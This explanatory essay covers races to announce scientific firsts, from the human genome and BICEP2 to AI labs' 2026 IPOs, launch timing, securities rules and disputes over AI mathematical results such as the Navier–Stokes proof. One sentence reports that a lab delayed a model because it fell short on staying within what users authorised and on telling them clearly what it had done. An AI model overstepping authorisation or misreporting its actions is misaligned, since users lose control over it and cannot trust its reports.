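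On June 26, 2000, Francis Collins and Craig Venter announced together at the White House that they had read the human genome. Collins represented the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international consortium, and Venter was president of its rival Celera, a company in Maryland. Celera had completed its work in nine months.

The dispute was about ownership as well as speed. Celera planned to sell access to genetic data, while the public project gave its data away. According to EBSCO's *Completion of the Sequencing of the Human Genome Is Announced*, President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair had jointly declared in March 2000 that basic genomic data belonged in the public domain and that patents should cover only inventions based on genes. Celera therefore had a business to protect, and the public project had to justify its large public budget while a private company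 appeared to be doing the same job faster.

To arrange the tie, Ari Patrinos, who directed the Department of Energy's part of the public project, invited Collins and Venter to his house for pizza. The three met alone, and Patrinos later called it "amazing how quickly the ice melted" (quoted in a Nature editorial, 2020). OpenAI later offered a joint release in one of the mathematical races.

Neither the public consortium nor Celera had finished sequencing the human genome when they announced their results. Emmett's *The Human Genome* describes the consortium's result as a "working draft" and Celera's as a "first assembly," and the White House called the two together a "first survey." Travis's *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* notes that one competitor was clearly ahead, even though officials had declared a tie. Neither side had published a paper yet, but they planned to publish simultaneously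 later that year. The two papers came out in February 2001, in different journals.

The claim held up because the official wording was modest. The announcement promised a highly accurate reference sequence within three years, and scientists delivered it on time. But declaring a tie didn't settle who deserved the credit. On the day of the announcement, Salon's *The great gene race* (2000) argued that the event was staged to show two men finishing together, and that Venter had really won.

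The negotiated tie ended more than a year of bitter exchanges in the press, but both sides still hurried to announce unfinished work, perhaps because each would have found it awkward to keep claiming progress while the other waited. Agreeing to share credit gives researchers more time only if they also agree on how complete the work must be.

### Gravitational waves, 2014

Many cosmologists think the universe expanded enormously in the first fraction of a second, an idea called inflation. The expansion would have produced gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, and these should have left a faint swirling pattern in the polarization of the oldest light in the sky. On March 17, 2014, the team behind BICEP2, a telescope in Antarctica, announced that it had found the pattern.

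The BICEP2 team released two papers on the day of its announcement, one on the results and one on the experiment, with more to follow. Its competitors therefore had something to read, unlike Pons and Fleischmann's. Jaffe (2014), a physicist on the competing experiment Polarbear, described the papers at the time. Polarbear had announced its own, less dramatic results six days earlier.

The trouble was that dust in the Milky Way also gives off polarized light. Scientists can distinguish it from an ancient signal by observing at several frequencies, because dust shines more brightly at higher ones. BICEP2 had observed at only one. The European Space Agency's Planck satellite measured polarization at seven, including a high one where dust stands out, but Planck's scientists had not yet published their full dust map. So the BICEP2 team estimated the dust from several models. One of them was a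 preliminary map taken from a Planck researcher's slides, according to Gizmodo's *Physicists are backing away from the biggest discovery*.

So the team's main rival held the data that could best test the claim. Waiting for the map would have given Planck and several other experiments looking for the same waves more time to announce first.

In June 2014 the BICEP2 team conceded that dust might account for much, and possibly all, of the signal, as Nature's *Gravitational wave team admits findings could amount to dust* reported. In September, Planck's scientists released a map showing enough dust in BICEP2's patch of sky to explain the whole result. The two teams pooled their data and, early in 2015, reported no compelling evidence of primordial gravitational waves.

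The telescope had detected a real signal, but the BICEP2 team was wrong about where it came from. Neil Turok, a physicist who had criticized the original claim, told Physics World that the pooled data ruled out the simplest models of inflation with 95 percent confidence. Some astronomers accused the team of "science by press release," according to Science News, while others thought it had been right to publicize such a large discovery. By Jaffe's account, other physicists could start looking for errors the day of the announcement, which is a point in the team's favor.

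### Was it money or credit?

Biogen and the University of Utah both had patents in mind and a rival close by, and both called a press conference before publishing. Only Biogen's claim was true, so early publicity alone doesn't prove that a claim is false. The two claims differed in their evidence. Weissmann's group had an extract that protected cells against viruses, and other groups soon made the same protein in far larger amounts. Most of those who tried Pons and Fleischmann's experiment found nothing.

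These four famous cases are useful for working out why scientists announced when they did, but they can't show how often early announcements turn out to be wrong, because people remember mainly the triumphs and the disasters.

Money explains Biogen's press conference better than competition for scientific credit does. Weissmann had scientific competitors and surely wanted the credit, but the *Nature* paper would have secured it. The press conference added publicity, which mattered to investors. A company with shareholders may also feel obliged to announce its results. When the biotechnology firm Chiron announced at a press conference that it had isolated a hepatitis virus, its associate director of business development argued that keeping quiet might have been illegal, according to The Scientist's *Industry Briefs*.

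Credit and money were both motives in the cold fusion case, and the broken agreement with Brigham Young helps to separate them. Simultaneous publication would have given each side a share of the credit, and Utah's claim was much more spectacular than Brigham Young's. A shared date was less attractive to a university worried about its patents, because a patent can shut a competitor out entirely. This suggests money mattered more to the administrators. Pons and Fleischmann may have cared more about credit, especially if they thought Jones was using their ideas.

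The BICEP2 team seems to have been racing for credit. It had no drug or energy source to patent, and after the announcement people talked about Nobel Prizes. Such a big discovery would presumably have helped with later grants, but there is no sign that the team timed the announcement around a funding request. In the genome race, the two sides wanted different kinds of money but the same credit. They negotiated over the credit because, unlike the money, it could be shared.

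### What does press coverage add to citations?

Scientists who go to the press early may hope that the attention will bring them scientific credit. In 1991 the sociologist David Phillips and three colleagues published a study that used a newspaper strike to test whether it does.

Phillips and colleagues compared articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979 that the *New York Times* had covered with others of the same type, from the same issue, that it had not. The covered articles received 73 percent more citations in the first year, according to a press release from the University of California, San Diego, where Phillips worked (UCSD 1991). They received significantly more citations in each of the ten years after publication.

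The coverage itself seems to have drawn extra citations. During a strike of about 12 weeks in 1978, the *Times* produced a reduced edition for the record but didn't sell it to the public. Its journalists still chose medical articles to cover, but almost nobody read the coverage. If the newspaper had only been good at picking important research, the articles it chose during the strike should have drawn extra citations too, but they were cited no more than the comparison articles.

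The design is clever, but the strike covered only a few months of one journal. *How open science helps researchers succeed* calls the study small, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Journalists putting out a reduced edition may also have chosen stories differently than usual. Since other news outlets often followed the *Times* in choosing stories, the 73 percent may include the effect of their coverage. The university overstated the result in its press release, which said that the strike comparison "disproves" the idea that the newspaper was just choosing papers that would have been widely cited anyway.

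Later studies found a smaller role for publicity. *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (Antonoyiannakis, 2021) describes research on a daily email listing of new astrophysics preprints. Papers near the top of the list draw more citations, partly because authors time their best work to appear there. Papers that reached the top by accident also gained citations, but fewer than those timed to appear there. Visibility therefore helps, but much of its apparent benefit comes from better papers getting more publicity.

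Antonoyiannakis's own data on *Physical Review Letters* support the same conclusion. The journal chooses its cover images mainly for their looks, and all else being equal, a place on the cover predicted at most 1.5 extra citations a year. The strongest predictor was a commentary by an outside expert, which editors commission only after further rounds of scrutiny. In a raw comparison of 273 papers on environmental health, those with press releases had a citation rate two-thirds higher, according to *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research*. That is close to Phillips's figure, but it includes the effect of whatever made someone think a paper deserved a press release.

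So publicity probably brings some scientific credit, though less than 73 percent. This gives some support to Rubin and Schneider's view that scientists credit the names they hear. But other scientists could already read all of these papers. None of the studies measures what happens when someone holds a press conference without a paper, and Pons and Fleischmann's experience suggests that any benefit may not last.

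### Where does exaggeration start?

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, checked whether results overstated in science news had already been overstated before journalists became involved. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal article behind each one and 668 resulting news stories.

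They checked all three texts for advice to change behavior, causal claims based only on correlation, and claims about people based on results from animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "linked to cancer risk" ranks below "might increase cancer risk," which ranks below "increases cancer risk." They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

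| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or cell results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but far less than critics usually suggest. Universities generally draft press releases with the scientists and issue them only with their approval, so Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists.

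The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may both tend to overstate certain journal articles. Sumner and colleagues also measured exaggeration against the journal article, without judging whether each claim was scientifically justified. A fair press release could therefore look exaggerated next to a cautious article, and a bad one could look accurate if the article was already overblown. They think the second problem is more common, which would mean their figures are too low. The same team later found much the same pattern for causal claims in press releases from leading journals, and a study of press releases from Dutch universities reached a similar conclusion, according to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*.

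Exaggerating didn't clearly win more coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated advice, 59 percent led to at least one news story, compared with 52 percent of the others. The gap was also about seven percentage points for the other two kinds of exaggeration. Chance could explain each gap, but the samples were too small to rule out a benefit of 20 points or more. Press releases that included caveats did no worse than those without, although few included any. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer overstated causal claims in press releases after these results came out, and the results may have contributed to the drop.

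Being first is much more clearly linked to coverage. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared first reports of a link, such as one between a gene and a disease, with later studies of the same link. Newspapers covered 13.1 percent of the first reports and 2.4 percent of the later ones. They covered first and later studies of lifestyle at similar rates, but in other areas they covered 13.1 percent of first reports and 1.2 percent of later ones. The studies that newspapers covered often failed to hold up when other scientists repeated the work, and readers were unlikely to hear about the failures.

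## What do AI labs gain from investors and recruits by announcing first?

Biogen's 1980 press conference mattered most to investors, who could not judge the company's science themselves. Investors in frontier labs have much the same problem, with far more money involved. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI prepared for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

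### The labs' finances in late 2026

A company planning an American IPO files an S-1 registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can submit a draft confidentially first. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft, and OpenAI made the same announcement a week later, AP (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was disclosing the step because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Some analysts thought the order could be decisive because investors might not want to buy into two such large offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

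Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion involved no cash. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this non-cash loss arose because Anthropic had to revalue notes it had issued to investors when its shares became more valuable. Its cash flow for the half-year was positive.

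Trading in Anthropic's shares began on November 19. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO, by selling shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

OpenAI has not published an S-1. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 results public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). In September 2026, investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). By early November, it had raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25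 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). On December 1, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise the rest of the $20 billion it wanted and had moved its IPO to the first half of 2027 (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced a confidential draft | June 1, 2026 | June 8, 2026 |
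| Published its S-1 | October 26, 2026 | Not yet |
| Latest full accounts | Revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | Revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 |
| Latest fundraising | $81.3 billion | $11 billion of up to $20 billion |
| Valuation at that price | About $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The revenue figures cover different periods, so comparing them exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Until October, investors mostly had to compare run rates, which project a year's revenue from a recent shorter period. Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July. The latest one OpenAI had published, from earlier in the year, was above $25 billion.

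### Why would an investor care who was first?

Investors are paying for a lab's future models, but they can try only the ones it has released. They cannot try its internal models or see how quickly it is improving. Before Anthropic published its S-1, even basic facts about the company were unavailable. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 in June, but said the S-1 could move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5. Small investors know even less, and Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its IPO shares for them, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

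If a lab announces that its internal model has solved a famous problem, investors may reason that a lab with a weak model could not have done this except at enormous expense. They conclude that the lab is probably strong, so they will pay more for its shares. The lab can foresee this, which gives it a reason to pursue and publicize such results even if nobody will ever pay for the solution itself.

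Economists call this signaling. Michael Spence set out the general argument in 1973, using the example of job applicants who get a degree to show employers their ability. Employers can learn from the degree even if it teaches the applicants nothing useful, as long as it is harder for less able people to get.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when that difference in cost shrinks. Investors would value a strong lab at 100 and a weak one at 60, but they can't tell them apart, so they value each at 80. A capability milestone costs the strong lab 10. If it would cost the weak lab 50, only the strong lab will pursue it, because the weak lab would spend 50 to raise its value by 40. If the weak lab's cost falls to 15, both labs will announce a milestone.

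| | Strong lab's value, minus its costs | Weak lab's value, minus its costs | Can investors tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither announces | 80 | 80 | No |
| Milestone costs the weak lab 50 | 90 | 60 | Yes |
| Milestone costs the weak lab 15 | 70 | 65 | No |

In the last row, both labs are worse off than if neither had announced anything. But neither can stop alone, because investors would take a lab's silence as a sign of weakness and value that lab at 60.

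A result is better evidence of a lab's ability when the lab is the first to announce it. Once one lab has shown that an AI can solve a problem, others know it is possible and may know roughly how, so repeating the feat proves less. But a narrow win is weak evidence that the winner is the better lab, just as winning was weak evidence of quality in Hill and Stein's races. Although the headlines will name only the winner, a lab that announces a result two days before its rival is probably about equal to that rival.

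Labs can also make weak evidence look strong. They can choose the benchmark on which their model does best, spend far more on computing than any customer would, or say little about how much human experts helped. A result that outsiders can check is therefore a better signal than a score the lab reports about itself, but even a correct answer doesn't show how much computing or human help it took. Tests by independent groups help. For example, METR, which measures what AI models can do, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

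Investors also have reason to care about small leads because, if each model helps to build the next, a lab that is slightly ahead today could be much further ahead in two years. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI. Merton's Matthew effect is similar, in that each grant helps a scientist win the next. Investors who believe leads grow this way should place a high value on a sign that one lab has pulled ahead, and may overreact to a false one.

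### Recruits and computing power

Researchers choosing between labs face some of the same uncertainty as investors. They can judge published work much better than most investors can, and they have friends in the industry, but they can't use a lab's internal models before they join. If a lab announces a result first, that suggests they would have good tools and strong colleagues there.

An announcement may also affect recruits' pay, since labs pay staff partly in shares. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. If an announcement persuades investors that a lab's shares are worth more, an offer of the same number of shares becomes more attractive to a recruit.

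Some researchers also want scientific credit, which they cannot earn from work that their employer keeps secret. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same young biologists had received from different employers. Offers from firms that let scientists publish tended to pay less, which suggests that the biologists would give up some salary for the chance of recognition. A lab that announces discoveries and names the people behind them can offer recruits some credit for being first as well as a salary. It is unclear how much this matters in AI, because there is little direct evidence on whether announcements change where researchers choose to work.

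To get computing power, a lab has to persuade its suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's account, and had $131 billion on hand before its IPO. That money and the $81.3 billion raised in November cover only about a quarter of the total, so most of the rest must come from future revenue or investors. A company that builds data centers for a lab therefore needs to believe the lab will still be doing well years from now, as a bank does before making a long loan.

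Some suppliers also own part of the lab. In 2025 OpenAI paid nearly half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If outsiders become more confident in OpenAI, Microsoft's stake is worth more and OpenAI is more likely to be able to pay its bills. But a supplier that large can also demand information in private, and presumably relies less on public announcements than a small shareholder does.

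### Releases on the same day

Labs that want to seem ahead have a reason to announce just before a rival, or right after so the rival doesn't get all of that day's coverage. Several releases in 2026 fit this pattern.

On February 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. ForkLog, a technology news site, reports that the two companies had planned to launch at the same time, but Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. OpenAI called its model its most capable coding agent to date, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote minutes later that it "feels like more of a step forward than the benchmarks suggest." OODA Loop, which quotes both remarks, describes OpenAI's launch as timed to coincide with Anthropic's but gives no evidence that this was deliberate. The 15-minute change suggests more strongly that a lab wanted to announce first, since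 it is hard to see what else it would gain from so short a head start.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna "minutes later" (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*). Both labs stressed price. Anthropic said its model performed at the level of its flagship but cost about 40 percent less to run than the previous Opus. OpenAI presented its two models as versions of its own flagship for everyday work, at half the price of their predecessors. Each lab said it was passing savings on to customers (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). OpenAI can't have built and tested two models in minutes, so if it was responding to Anthropic, it chose only when to release models it had already finished.

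The two labs' releases coincided again on October 7. *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new interface and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, that day. This looks more like chance, because Anthropic had said on September 22 that Haiku 5.5 would follow within weeks.

Two labs will sometimes announce on the same day by chance. If each made 25 notable announcements a year, scattered at random over 250 working days, they would share a date two or three times a year on average. Launches within minutes of each other are less likely to be accidental, but the difference is smaller than it seems because technology companies in the same time zone often announce at the same hour of the morning.

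An announcement just before a rival's scheduled event is better evidence of intent, because the event's date is public. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, which Google had scheduled about two months earlier. OpenAI must have known the date, although it may have had other reasons for choosing that day.

Labs sometimes put other concerns ahead of announcing on time. OpenAI was expected to present GPT-6.1 Astra at its own developer conference on September 29, 2026, but held it back shortly before the event. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within what users had authorized and on telling them clearly what it had done (梁, 2026, *你放假，AI在进化*). Some bank analysts thought the delay also made business sense, because OpenAI could have lost large customers after a serious failure. Waiting was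 easier because OpenAI had other products to show that day.

### Do announcements bring in money?

The best way to test this would be an event study, which compares a company's share price just after an announcement with the price expected from the market's general movement. This has barely been possible for the labs. OpenAI has no public share price, and Anthropic's shares have traded for only about two weeks and are volatile. On the first day they rose to $114.99, then fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon, a swing large enough to hide the effect of most announcements. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price also depends on advertising and much else.

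Research on other companies is only loosely relevant. In 2023 the economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang ranked publicly traded American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After the release of ChatGPT, companies at the top of the ranking earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than those at the bottom. So investors react to news about what AI can do, but the study doesn't show whether they reward the lab that reaches a new capability first.

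A hurried announcement can reduce a company's market value. On February 6, 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard, a day before Microsoft held an event about AI in its search engine. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Reporters pointed out the error two days later, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Investors were also reacting to Microsoft's event and to a disappointing presentation by Google, so the error probably doesn't account for the whole loss.

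The evidence on private fundraising is limited to individual cases, of which OpenAI's is the most instructive. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. 吕 (2026) argues in *刚劝行业刹车自己却猛踩油门，OpenAI在急什么？* that OpenAI needed to show the market it was still at the frontier before an IPO. This is plausible, but it is a journalist's inference from the timing. Within about a week of the announcement, Altman was calling it a bad moment to go public. If money was a motive, the private fundraising then under way fits the date better than an IPO.

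The announcement may have been meant to impress investors, but it didn't get OpenAI the valuation it wanted. Seven weeks later, the company had cut its target to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Anthropic's IPO can't explain the cut, because the IPO came almost a month later, though it may have made the remaining money harder to raise. The case suggests that a spectacular first can't make up for doubts about a company's finances, but it doesn't prove that the announcement was worthless, because investors might have offered even less without the mathematics.

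Anthropic's rise also suggests that revenue matters to investors. When the company submitted its draft IPO filing in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed its lead over rivals largely to its early focus on business customers, and warned that the lead could be fleeting. Announcements should matter most when investors have little other information. Now that Anthropic has to publish regular accounts, its shareholders have less need to infer its prospects from announcements, while OpenAI's investors still know comparatively little.

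### What the law allows

American securities law limits what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the general public before it has publicly filed its registration statement. A confidential draft doesn't count as filing. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, and it can include publicity that stirs up interest in a company's shares without mentioning them. If a company breaks the rule, the SEC can delay the offering, and people who bought shares may be able to demand their money back.

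After filing, the company can promote the offering, mainly through its prospectus and a road show (a series of presentations to investors), but it can't complete any sales until the registration takes effect. It must make the S-1 public at least 15 days before the road show starts, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. This gives investors time to read the accounts before the sales pitch.

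The limits on publicity have exceptions. Rule 135 lets a company announce, with few details, that it plans an offering. Anthropic used this rule on June 1, when it said in a short statement that it had not yet set the price or the number of shares. Companies may also privately ask large institutions whether they would be interested in buying.

Rule 169 matters most for publicity races. It lets a company that is not yet public keep releasing factual business information, including advertisements, if it has regularly released the same kind before and intends it for customers or others rather than investors. A lab that has announced models and research results for years can probably continue. The rule therefore does little to slow a publicity race and favors companies that were already announcing a lot before they decided to sell shares.

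Forecasts are riskier, because Rule 169 does not cover them. In early September OpenAI said that it had built an AI able to work as a research intern, and that it was aiming for a fully automated researcher by March 2028. The rule might protect the first statement, which is a factual claim, but not the second, which is a forecast. The forecast could be illegal only if the SEC regarded it as part of an offer of shares. Google ran into the same rules before its own IPO in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with its founders. Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus, which made the company legally responsible for what they had said.

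False statements to investors are illegal even in private fundraising, whether or not the company plans an IPO. Leaving out a fact can also count as fraud if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. A lab that told investors its model had solved a problem alone, when human experts had supplied the main idea, could face legal trouble even if the solution was correct.

The SEC has applied these rules to claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had misled investors about how much human help its drive-through ordering system needed. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged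 the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that contractors overseas made the app's supposedly automated purchases.

In each of these cases, regulators said a company had claimed an ability it did not have or a use of AI that was not real. It would be much harder to bring a case against a lab that announced a real result before outsiders could assess it, or that made a narrow lead sound large. Courts usually treat vague boasts, such as calling a model the most capable yet, as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

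## What happened when AI labs raced for mathematical firsts?

Mathematics suits a lab that wants to announce a first, because outsiders can check an answer without using the model that found it. But confirming that an answer is correct doesn't settle whether it was new, who should have announced it, or when. AI labs have argued over all three questions since 2025.

### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary school students write full proofs for six problems over two days, with each problem worth up to seven points. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested an internal model on that year's problems under the students' time limits. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for a gold medal.

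OpenAI announced its Olympiad score on Saturday, July 19, the day of the closing ceremony in Australia. It had asked three former medalists to grade its proofs. Google DeepMind announced on Monday, July 21, after the Olympiad's coordinators had graded its proofs by the standards they used for students. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking scheme, which the organizers keep private. He had a point, since one lost mark would have turned gold into silver. But OpenAI posted its proofs publicly, and nobody seems to have found a serious error.

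People also disagreed about how long the organizers had asked labs to wait, so that the students could enjoy their success first.

| Who | When labs could announce, by their account |
|---|---|
| Noam Brown, OpenAI | After the closing ceremony, which is what one organizer asked of him |
| Joseph Myers, an Olympiad coordinator | At least a week after the ceremony, in the coordinators' general view |
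| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Once experts had verified the results and the students had received their due |
| Harmonic, an AI startup | July 28, at the request of the Olympiad's board |

These accounts are mostly compatible. Brown said that OpenAI had declined an invitation to a version of the contest using Lean and had no other arrangement with the Olympiad, so a request to the participating labs might never have reached it. Google DeepMind said it had permission to announce on July 21, which was also less than a week after the ceremony. Myers reported that the jury and coordinators thought it rude to announce before the closing party, as OpenAI had done. OpenAI was first by two days, with the same score as Google DeepMind.

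### The Erdős claim

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

Bloom called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. When his site listed a problem as open, it meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which people had already solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post, and Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

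The error seems to have been made in haste, because an email to Bloom would have caught it. Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck had accurately described an earlier find of the same kind as a feat of literature search. Literature search is useful to mathematicians, but it attracts less attention than a claim to have solved ten problems.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

Bubeck was also at the center of a much larger dispute eleven months later. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Twelve hours earlier, mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published proofs about closely related equations.

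The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Leaving out the condition that the fluid can't be compressed, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid moving at velocity *u*. The right side gives the forces that cause it, which are differences in pressure (*p*), friction within the fluid (set by its viscosity, *ν*) and any outside force (*f*), such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or a singularity. This can't happen in a real fluid, so the equations would stop describing real fluids at that point.

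Setting *ν* to zero removes the friction and gives the Euler equations. Friction tends to smooth out motion, which makes a blowup harder to get. Setting *f* to zero gives the unforced version of either problem, where any blowup has to come from the fluid's own motion. In the forced version, the mathematician can also choose an outside force to push the fluid.

The official rules require the force *f* to be smooth. Without a rule like this, the forced problem would be trivial. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* notes that anyone can write down a flow that blows up and then define *f* as whatever makes the two sides of the equation balance. It is hard to find a flow whose speed grows without limit while the force stays well behaved.

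| Problem | Friction | Outside force | Who announced a blowup proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler | No | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Unforced Euler | No | None | OpenAI |
| Forced Navier–Stokes | Yes | Smooth | OpenAI |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes | Yes | None | Neither |

Buckmaster and Alpöge also proved blowups for two simpler fluid equations, and Lean confirmed their results. They believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but had not finished checking it.

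OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks. If *τ* is the time left before the blowup and *h* is a fixed number below 1/100, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks in proportion to *τ*^(1/2) and its height in proportion to *τ*^(1/2 − *h*), while its top speed grows in proportion to *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*). The core's volume is therefore proportional to *τ*^(3/2 − *h*). Its energy, which scales as the volume times the square of the speed, is proportional to *τ*^(1/2 − 3*h*). This falls to zero, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy. If *h* is 0.005, then each time *τ* falls to a hundredth of its value, the top speed rises about tenfold and the core's energy falls to about a ninth.

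The hard part is the ring around the core, where the vortex has to join the calmer fluid outside. Without a correction, the flow there would need an outside force that also became infinite. OpenAI's model added a series of ripples that grow by drawing energy from the vortex and then die away. The momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force, leaving a smooth one.

The Clay Institute's official description offers four versions of the problem. Two require a proof that an unforced fluid always stays smooth. The other two, C and D, require an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth force. OpenAI proved C and D. Many experts think of the problem without the force, so some may see this as a loophole, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, said he was thrilled that the problem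 was solved.

### Who had the idea?

Both sides drew heavily on work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Most specialists were looking for blowups with computer simulations. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead combined an infinite series of flows, each well behaved, into one that blew up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, which the Clay rules don't allow. The AI-assisted teams still had to make the total force smooth.

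Buckmaster credited the two with the basic idea and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. On September 8, the section on earlier work in OpenAI's paper named neither of them. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society (2026) wrote that the solution followed a strategy closely related to the pair's, and it listed the numbers of the references to them in OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had apparently added those references in between.

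OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in August, when three mathematicians objected to how it had presented ten results from its Astra model. One of them, Stephen Miller, said a result relied on a 2016 paper of his. OpenAI promised updates in line with normal academic practice, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts and documents from the dispute.

### How the race unfolded

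Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. Buckmaster said the collaboration was personal, that neither employer was involved, and that he paid for his group's tools from his research funds.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain the forced Euler proof |
| August 22 | Lean confirms it, and they begin turning it into a readable paper |
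| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumor that AI has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumor |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started |
| September 6 | Lean confirms it, and Bubeck speaks with Buckmaster twice |
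| September 7, 11:58 p.m. in New York | Buckmaster posts the pair's results and a statement about OpenAI's conduct |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces its proof, and Bubeck replies to Buckmaster |

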